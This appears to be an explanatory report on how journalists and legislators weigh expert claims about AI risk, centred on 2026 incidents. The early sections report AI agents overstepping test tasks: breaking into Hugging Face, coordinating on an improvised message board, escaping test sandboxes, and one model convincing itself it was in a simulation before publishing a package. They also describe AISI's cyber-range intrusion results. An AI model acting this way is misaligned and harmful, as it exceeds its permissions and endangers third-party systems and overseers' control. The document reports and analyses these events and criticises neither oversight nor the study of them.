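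If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 is compatible with a true rate from about 4.5% to 14%. The set-up also differed from OpenAI's, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. AISI's result therefore supports the general claim that current agents overstep their tasks during hacking tests, but does not confirm the details of OpenAI's account. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, and that most of the models that did so used basic means such as exposed passwords.

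A lay reader cannot judge whether the result carries over to ordinary use, which most of the public would probably like to know. OpenAI reported that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But OpenAI designed that measurement too, and its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR thought only that the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

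A ratio is also hard to interpret without a starting rate. Suppose 3% of runs led to an attack. A hundredfold drop would still leave 300 attacks for every million such tasks. Most people never give ChatGPT an impossible hacking task, so the true rate for ordinary use may be close to zero. A specialist with access to the models would have to measure it.

### Casar's questions to Anthropic

Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents in July. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter from members of Congress asking about them. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote back on his own, calling the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered questions about the task prompts. He also asked it to publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, including METR's full findings, since Anthropic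 had agreed to work with METR on a review.

Most of Casar's questions require no computer science. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, about one in 47,000. Casar asked which models, dates and types of test the runs covered. If only a small share of those runs gave a model any chance to misbehave, the rate in that share would be much higher. He also noted that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and there may have been more incidents than this late search found.

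Anthropic had assured Casar that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. That seems right, and outsiders can't evaluate OpenAI's hundredfold figure either.

The logs would still leave some questions open. In one incident, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Even specialists disagree about how far a model's written reasoning reveals why it acted. Casar's office would also need somebody to read the logs. METR's specialist investigators could not read everything themselves, even with roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

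Other members of Congress faced the same difficulty that month. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, planned a closed briefing for his colleagues with Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

### Congress's old technology office and what replaced it

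Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 with a board drawn equally from both parties and both chambers. The office's staff brought in outside experts for each study and usually set out policy options without recommending one.

In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, on space weapons meant to shoot down Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had other experts review it and stood by it. Legislators without the technical knowledge to judge the weapons could therefore consult people who worked for neither the Pentagon nor its contractors.

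A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995 to save money. Some members had also complained that its studies arrived too late to be useful. That complaint would carry more weight today, since many of the office's studies took a year or more, while METR and Redwood finished theirs in a month. Since 2019, a team in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done some of the same work. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it.

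Universities and companies fill part of the gap. Stanford gave congressional staff a three-day course starting on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists sessions on data, chips, health care, robots, schools, energy and law, as well as an hour on making AI safe and robust and another on agents. No session title mentions loss of control or the July incident, although speakers may have discussed both.

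The main dinner was about "U.S.-led Innovation". Its speakers included Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the Stanford institute and runs an AI company. John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, spoke on the last evening. A course like this can teach staff what a benchmark is and whom to call, but three days is too short to teach anyone how to audit a benchmark.

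OpenAI and Anthropic also held separate classified briefings on their new hacking-capable models for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Developers know their own models best, but someone else should check what they say. California has begun to provide for such checks. LaCasse reports that one new state law requires an agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and another creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.

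### What the UK AI Security Institute measured in December 2026

The British government hired its own testers by setting up AISI within the science and technology department in 2023. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed the 10 bad runs described above and explained that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to see what they can do. It had an obvious reason to keep quiet about a failure in its own testing, so the disclosure is modest evidence of its honesty.

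On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers deliberately left none in this one. Each agent started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login for it. Its task was to gain control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the agents no other information.

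GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get 12 successes in a row about once in twenty attempts, so this record does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails. Constantin (2026) based the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* on the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article gives the figures for both, so anyone who read past the headline would know the difference.

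AISI spent much of its technical report on the limits of the result, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.
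- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

A minister could infer that the best models can now find their way through a network with many standard defences, without human help and at a price a small-time criminal could afford. The minister could also infer that this ability is growing quickly, because a model first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency has the specialists to make that judgement, but it had also reviewed Zero Energy's design, so it is not a fully independent second opinion.

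The test does not show that a member of the public could do the same with ChatGPT, or that the attack would succeed while a company's security staff were watching. It also does not show what a model would do on its own initiative, because AISI had told these agents to attack. A minister who wants to know whether people could lose control of AI would learn more from the Hugging Face incident, even though that evidence was much messier.

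### METR's chart of task lengths

METR is probably best known for a chart it published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the success rate to the logarithm of the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The chart showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of roughly 3.3 times a year.

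In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. The horizon measures how long people take to do a task, but journalists often described it as the length of time that an AI can work by itself. A model may finish an hour's work in a few minutes. Journalists also tended to leave out that the horizon is based on a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the original chart, had a horizon of about an hour, which means that it would fail about half the time on programming tasks of that length. Its horizon was only about 15 minutes if METR required success 80% of the time. METR's tasks also had clear goals that a computer could score, so a model's horizon on messier work could be far shorter.

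The uncertainty was often left out as well. In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Few of METR's tasks took people longer than a working day, so the estimates became less precise as models improved.

Most of these mistakes overstated AI's abilities, but some sceptics made the opposite mistake. They dismissed the chart because success half the time is of little practical use. The horizon at 80% success had grown at nearly the same rate, though, so a stricter threshold lowers the line without making it much flatter.

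### A summary for governments

An official who reads about one chart or one incident at a time may find it hard to tell what they show together. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to help with that. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the second edition came out in February 2026. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well existing methods of managing those risks work. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. It also describes where experts disagree, which a lab reporting on its own model has little reason to do.

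The report stated in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board to organise an attack. This does not refute the report's statement about loss of control, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI shut the agents down. But an official who consulted the report that August was reading about an earlier generation of models.

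Test results go out of date even faster. In September the security firm Irregular wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December AISI had watched the model break into a hardened network in every completed run. The two targets were different, and the router mistake helped the model in AISI's test, so Irregular may have been right about what it tested. A minister who had repeated Irregular's conclusion in a speech would still have needed to correct it within three months.

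### How far outside evaluators depend on the labs

METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public material. Their agreement limited METR to seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound.

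Reporters could have missed how narrow METR and Redwood's review was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compared OpenAI's 37-page report with METR and Redwood's 91 pages, and explained that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period started on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude late May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed the warning signs.

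METR received no compensation from OpenAI apart from the free computing. But it acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, though readers may still wonder which passages would otherwise have been more critical.

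AISI depends on the labs too, though the government pays its staff. It gets advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, so a lab that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating.

People also move between labs and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both once worked at OpenAI. Experience inside a lab helps evaluators know what to look for, and the field is too small for every evaluator to hire only people without ties to the labs. But former lab employees may still have friends at the company or hope to work there again, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much either matters.

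A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made these ties more visible. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three denied this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

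Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that it objected to how they handled information. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, a reporter would need the messages and the policy that OpenAI says the three broke. METR could say what it received, but it has a relationship with OpenAI to protect. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have punished them for being too open with an evaluator. In either case, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell METR, which interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth for its August investigation.

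## Whom do reporters quote on AI risk, and why?

Studies of British and American newspapers have found that reporters covering AI quote people from AI companies more than any other group, even though journalists tend to regard university researchers as their most trustworthy sources. Reporters on a deadline also need sources who are easy to reach and have something definite to say.

### The hierarchy of credibility

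Media scholars call journalists' informal ranking of source types the "hierarchy of credibility". Jon Kåre Time explains that university researchers have traditionally been at the top because journalists consider their knowledge factual and think they face less political pressure. Think tanks and campaign groups rank lower because they have a cause to promote. A reporter who followed the ranking strictly would ask a computer science professor about extinction risk before asking the Center for AI Safety.

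Reporters are less strict than that. Time describes a Danish study by Laursen and Trapp, who telephoned the press officers of 55 interest groups and learned that the groups got into the news by conducting surveys, publishing reports and presenting themselves as experts. The researchers doubted that this would work on journalists, yet think tanks and NGOs made up more than half of the appearances in the three newspapers they studied.

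Independent researchers were still popular as experts, but they almost never talked about their own research, and more than half the time they argued for a cause. The think tanks usually cited their own evidence. In an earlier study of Danish newspapers from 1961 to 2001, Erik Albæk and colleagues found that the papers' use of researchers had grown sevenfold and had shifted from presenting the researchers' results to having them comment on current events.

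A professor's title therefore doesn't tell readers whether a quote rests on research. Bengio is reporting on his field when he describes an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. When he says governments should slow AI companies down, he is also giving a political opinion, as is LeCun when he argues against a slowdown.

The ranking also depends on reporters being able to tell professors from company employees. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) quotes a British technology journalist who complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". That was an exaggeration, but large companies had begun to offer academics joint positions. LeCun was a professor at New York University throughout his years at Meta.

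### Finding a quote before the deadline

According to Carlson, quoting sources as evidence also spares journalists the work of deciding who is right. Other scholars whom Time cites go further and say that journalists often check nothing unless something contradicts the source.

Leidecker-Sandmann found that German journalists covering COVID-19 tended to pick scientists with strong expertise in the crisis, whereas earlier research had mostly found a poor match between scientific expertise and media appearances. Journalists also want someone nearby who is free at short notice, talks well and will give a clear opinion. One of the most important factors in their choice is whether other journalists have already used the same expert.

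Reporters' preference for clear opinions probably makes AI researchers look more divided than they are. LeCun's "zero concerns" and Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die both fit in a headline. A researcher who puts the risk between 1% and 20%, and doubts that anyone can estimate it, is harder to quote. If reporters keep passing over such researchers, readers will mostly see the extremes.

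Technology reporters in Britain told Brennen and colleagues that they go back to the same people. One said that once you find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some had to meet traffic targets. A tabloid reporter admitted to taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them, and described this as "bridging the line with stealing". So an expert who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more. A reader who sees the same name in five newspapers may think five reporters have vetted that person, when perhaps only the first did.

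Albæk found that journalists, who are supposed to be objective, may need an expert to legitimise an angle they already have, and can try another expert if the first one doesn't support it. This is very easy to do with AI risk, since a reporter can call Yudkowsky for alarm or LeCun for reassurance.

In the worst cases, nobody checks that a quoted expert exists. Public relations firms now supply busy journalists with people who will comment on almost anything. According to Time, some "experts" quoted in British national newspapers had false credentials or sent in quotes written by AI, and a few were not real people.

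### What AI reporters say about their choices

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of AI doom stories, includes interviews with several reporters. They mostly explain why they cover warnings rather than why they call one researcher over another. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker pointed out that people pay more attention to threats than to good news. Will Knight of WIRED stressed how little anyone can know, and recalled Hassabis telling him that anyone who claims to know what AI will do is wrong.

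Readers seem to prefer alarming stories. Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote in 2023 that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. The worst-case article's headline quoted Yudkowsky. A source who predicts disaster therefore has an advantage unrelated to expertise. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, blames competition, since shallow or sensational stories cost less to produce and often draw more readers.

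Freethink argues that reporters should say who is issuing a warning, which movement shaped that person's ideas and who pays for the work. These are good questions, but the essay applies them mainly to people who warn about AI, and not to the "AI optimists", whom it portrays as simply building. A reporter who mentions that effective altruists fund a researcher should also mention, when quoting LeCun, that he chairs an AI company.

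### The publication's name as a shortcut

One experiment suggests how journalists judge material that they can't check. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had three journalists and three climate scientists rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment on a scale of one to five. The two groups' average ratings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.77), but their reasons differed. The journalists cited the publication's reputation most, while the scientists considered several things, above all the article's evidence, accuracy and impartiality.

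The journalists all gave one BBC article a five, and one of them mentioned the BBC brand. All three scientists gave it a three. They objected to the word "hothouse" in the headline because it suggests a runaway warming that can't happen on Earth. The scientists rated an article from the Daily Wire, a right-wing site, 1.67 points higher on average than the journalists did. They thought it was a reasonable report of a study with some problems, but one journalist marked it down because of what the site had published before.

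Only three journalists took part, none of them a science reporter, and they rated finished articles rather than choosing whom to call. Still, reputation is what a non-specialist can see, and reporters who trust an article because the BBC published it may well trust an expert because the BBC interviewed her.

### Counting the sources in AI news

Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in December 2018. About 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

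The following year, Brennen and colleagues used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched 34 British and 80 American outlets for their names, going back to 1980. In each country, ten researchers received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half received none. A researcher's citation count had no detectable effect on how often the outlets mentioned them.

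The 49 researchers with ties to industry, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the mentions. In Britain, researchers with industry ties averaged about eight times as many mentions as those without, and in the United States about eleven times as many. After adjusting for citations, field, career length and gender, Brennen and colleagues estimated ratios of 35 for Britain and 21 for the United States, but these estimates are very uncertain. Companies' large press offices may explain part of the gap. Companies also like to hire famous researchers, so fame may lead to industry jobs as well as result from them.

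*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat noticed that the newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert", as if real expertise were inside the companies.

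Barakat does not give the number of articles. The 67% also includes many people whom the reporter could hardly have left out, since a story about a lawsuit against X has to mention Elon Musk, and one about a new chatbot will normally quote its maker. The figure therefore doesn't show whom the newspaper consults when someone claims that AI is dangerous.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is a more detailed study of an earlier period, July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It covers 208 articles with AI as a central topic from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, with high agreement. People from companies appeared as sources in 155 of the articles, independent researchers and engineers in 134, politicians and officials in 35, and activists in eight.

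Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were developing the product as having one. The articles differed greatly in tone:

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
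| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some of the difference probably arises when the reporter picks a subject, before developers could talk the reporter into writing a favourable story. A reporter covering a new medical tool will call its inventors, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call the lawyer. Reporters can also add their own criticism. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

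### How much of the coverage mentions extinction

Very few of those 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers the years after ChatGPT with a much larger sample of English-language news from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. Of 16,312 such articles, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as loss of privacy. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks, and these made up just under 3% of all the AI articles retrieved. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

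These percentages are rough. In a test on 1,060 harms the researchers had sorted by hand, GPT-4o put about 15% into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are underrepresented.

A different set of categories can give a very different impression. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries. It places 20% of the American articles that described harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and human extinction. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about systems that don't work properly, and right-leaning ones mostly about loss of control and extinction. It would be badly wrong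 to quote the 20% as the share of stories about AI doom.

The low figures are hard to reconcile with Freethink's complaint that doom stories flooded the media in 2023, but both may be partly right. These studies count each article once, however many people read it, and a few dramatic articles can attract far more readers than hundreds of reports on products and jobs.

None of the studies measured how reporters weighed the sources they left out. Suppose a reporter working on Coxon's warning calls six researchers. Two don't answer, one wants to stay anonymous, and one gives a careful explanation that the editor cuts for length. A content analysis can count only the remaining two. It can't distinguish a reporter who judged the other four unreliable from one who ran out of time. To find out, researchers would have to observe newsrooms or read reporters' notes and drafts. The studies also don't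 separate the sources in stories about extinction from those in other AI stories. The most recent sample ends in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned.

### False balance and the lesson from climate change

False balance means giving two views equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. The tobacco industry exploited this for years. As long as it could produce an expert who called the dangers of smoking unproven, reporters felt obliged to quote him alongside the scientists who knew smoking was dangerous. Climate coverage later had the same problem. If 97 out of 100 specialists agree and a reporter quotes one person from each side, the three who disagree get half the quotes.

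Time distinguishes two forms of false balance. In the first, a reporter quotes an expert against someone with no expertise on the subject. In the second, both sources are experts, but the reporter understates how much stronger the evidence is on one side. Some reporters do this to be fair, and others because they can't assess the evidence. Some critics suspect cowardice, because a reporter who quotes both sides is less likely to be accused of bias.

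The remedy for false balance in climate coverage was to report the scientific consensus and stop treating its opponents as equals. Vanessa Schipani, a fact-checker who became a philosopher, told Time that journalists now know this lesson, but that it doesn't help with most science that bears on policy, where there is seldom a firm consensus. Surveys of AI researchers find a wide range of estimates of extinction risk, so a reporter could not truthfully write "experts agree" for either side.

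Experts, like officials, can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. In Schipani's example, scientists have to say whether a useful pesticide is toxic before the data are complete. Some worry more about banning a harmless product and others about allowing a poisonous one, so they want different amounts of proof. AI researchers may differ in the same way.

Some questions in the AI dispute have well-supported answers, and for those the lesson from climate coverage still applies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as both companies confirmed. Giving equal space to someone who denied it would create false balance, however eminent that person was. A source's expertise also has to fit the question. Kai Kupferschmidt, a science journalist, told Time that many reporters in the pandemic would interview any virologist, although some of the best known had spent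 their careers on HIV. Similarly, a pioneer of neural networks may know less about computer break-ins than an ordinary security engineer.

### Three ways to report the dispute

The simplest way to report the dispute over extinction is to give each side equal space, such as three sentences each for Bengio and LeCun. This treats the two men fairly, and the reporter doesn't have to judge between them. But readers don't learn how many researchers hold views close to either man's, and a question of probability looks like a choice between yes and no. Equal space is also easy to manipulate, since whoever picks the two speakers decides where the middle appears to be.

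A reporter can instead tell readers how many specialists hold each view. This works well when the question has a clear answer and almost everyone gives the same one. With extinction risk, the result depends heavily on the wording. Imagine ten researchers who put the chance at 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%. A reporter could accurately write "Nine in ten experts think AI will probably not wipe out humanity" or "Most experts see at least a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity". The first headline sounds closer to LeCun's view and the second to Bengio's. A reporter who uses such figures should give the exact question and the spread of answers, and say who counted as an expert.

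The third way is to explain why the experts disagree. The science writer Angela Saini told Time that she collects the different views and makes the disagreement part of her story. She doesn't think journalists should rule on genuine disputes between scientists, but they should still reflect how strong the evidence is on each side. Schipani suggests asking why an expert rejects the other explanation, what evidence would change the expert's mind, whether anybody is looking for that evidence, and which harm worries the expert most. A reporter can ask these questions without technical training.

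If a reporter put these questions to Bengio and LeCun, the discussion would soon turn to the AI agents that escaped from test sandboxes. Bengio sees the escapes as signs that AI can plan over long periods, while LeCun attributes them to badly built sandboxes. The reporter could ask each what he would expect agents to do in a well-built sandbox, then take the answers to a security specialist who works for neither. Readers would still not know who is right about extinction, but they would know one question that future tests might settle.

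The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, covered the one-sentence statement on extinction in a short article. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a June interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, said the article simply reported the statement and mentioned that people had differing "takes" on the dangers. He then explained that specialists disagree about whether anyone will ever build a machine superintelligence and how long that might take, which tells readers more than the fact that opinions differ.

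Explaining a disagreement takes more space and preparation than a daily reporter usually has. Some research that Schipani cites also suggests that people trust science less when coverage emphasises disagreement. Other studies are more encouraging, including a German one in which scientists gained credibility, especially with the most sceptical people, when they gave their own view and acknowledged that others could reasonably differ.

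For extinction risk, the third way is usually best, because experts really do disagree and readers can't judge the disagreement from two experts' names and conclusions. Even a short news item has room for a sentence on why they disagree. Equal space is acceptable when a reporter has only an hour, if the two speakers represent the main views. Figures on expert opinion are useful with either approach, but they are a poor substitute for explaining the experts' reasons.

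## How do legislators and their staff decide whom to believe?

Legislators rarely have time to study a claim about AI, so they tend to judge it by who makes it, who recommended that person and whether people they respect take it seriously. They can question an expert for longer than most reporters can. There is little direct evidence on what persuades legislators about extinction risk, and most of it comes from people who were trying to persuade them.

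### Little time, few staff and many subjects

A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have none. These figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), an account by a policy adviser at ControlAI. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Parliamentary staff often told ControlAI that they wanted to learn more about AI but had no time.

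Members of the US Congress also have to make policy on subjects they aren't experts in, from climate change to agriculture, so they rely on outsiders (Ban, Park and You, *How Congress Gathers Information*, 2025).

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed.

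Officials' opinions still changed quickly. The share who thought governments should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected its overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, though Hatz and colleagues can't prove that the release caused the change. Many officials probably formed a view on AI without feeling that they understood it.

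### ControlAI's briefings in the British parliaments

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant they occasionally used a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One aide thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because the parliamentarian saw that as the board's job.

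ControlAI asked the lawmakers it briefed to support a public statement, and one in three did. This surprised the campaigners, because staff and MPs who saw the wording beforehand had told them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that there had been 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, or about 59 of the 650 in the House of Commons. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by then.

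The share of lawmakers who signed after a briefing also seems to have risen. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, lgonza and a co-author put it at about 48.5% in May 2026, excluding those who already supported the campaign. For the average to rise from a third to nearly a half, well over half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed after May 2025 must have signed, unless some of those briefed earlier changed their minds.

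A cautious MP could sign the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. It opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whether or not AI is dangerous. Signatories then assert that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the British government to introduce the binding regulation it had promised.

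### The bare claim and the list of names

In one of two briefing openings that García Martínez compares, the campaigner says that AI poses an extinction risk. The lawmaker will probably ask how, and the campaigner must then explain runaway AI to someone who may never have heard of it. García Martínez admits lacking the authority to make that case convincingly alone.

In the second, the campaigner quotes the one-sentence statement of 2023 and hands over the list of signatories, explaining who Hinton and Bengio are and pointing out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers remark that even Bill Gates is on it. Lawmakers then want to know why the people who build AI are worried about it, and the campaigner can start explaining.

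The second opening replaces a claim the lawmaker can't check with the easily checked fact that Hinton signed. It also moves the burden of proof from the campaigner to the signatories, much as a reporter does by quoting a source. However, the names are only a reason to listen. A lawmaker who signs because of them adds no evidence that AI is dangerous, for the reason Goldman gave about followers, so it would be a mistake to count the 100 parliamentarians as 100 further judgements.

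Some lawmakers objected that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. ControlAI answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Because the objection was about honesty, citing more eminent people would not have answered it.

It is hard to say how much the list of names achieved, because García Martínez judged the two openings from experience and did not assign them at random. ControlAI could randomize them by tossing a coin before each meeting. With 70 briefings in each group, this test would reliably detect only a large difference, such as 33% signing after one opening and 56% after the other, but it would still be better evidence than an adviser's impression.

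The signature rates have similar weaknesses. The campaigners report their own results. Most of the meetings began with unsolicited emails, and the politicians who accepted were probably more curious or more worried than those who never replied. There was no control group of similar politicians who heard a different message or none at all, so some of those who signed might have done so just from reading the news. García Martínez does take one sensible precaution. British politicians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so ControlAI counts what they do afterwards and gives less weight to their compliments.

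### Did ControlAI recruit unusually fast?

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. They disclose a conflict of interest: they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

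Their figures allow a less flattering comparison. ControlAI's total includes members of the Lords and of the devolved legislatures, while two of the other campaigns counted only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. The last column of this table counts MPs alone:

| Campaign | What MPs supported | Supporters | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | about 35 |
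| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | Climate change bill | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

On this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. But it had only about three people briefing British politicians, and most of the politicians were new to its subject. When the People's Pledge began, most of the public already wanted a referendum. MPs could support Friends of the Earth's Big Ask just by signing an early day motion, a motion that takes almost no effort to sign and that Parliament seldom debates.

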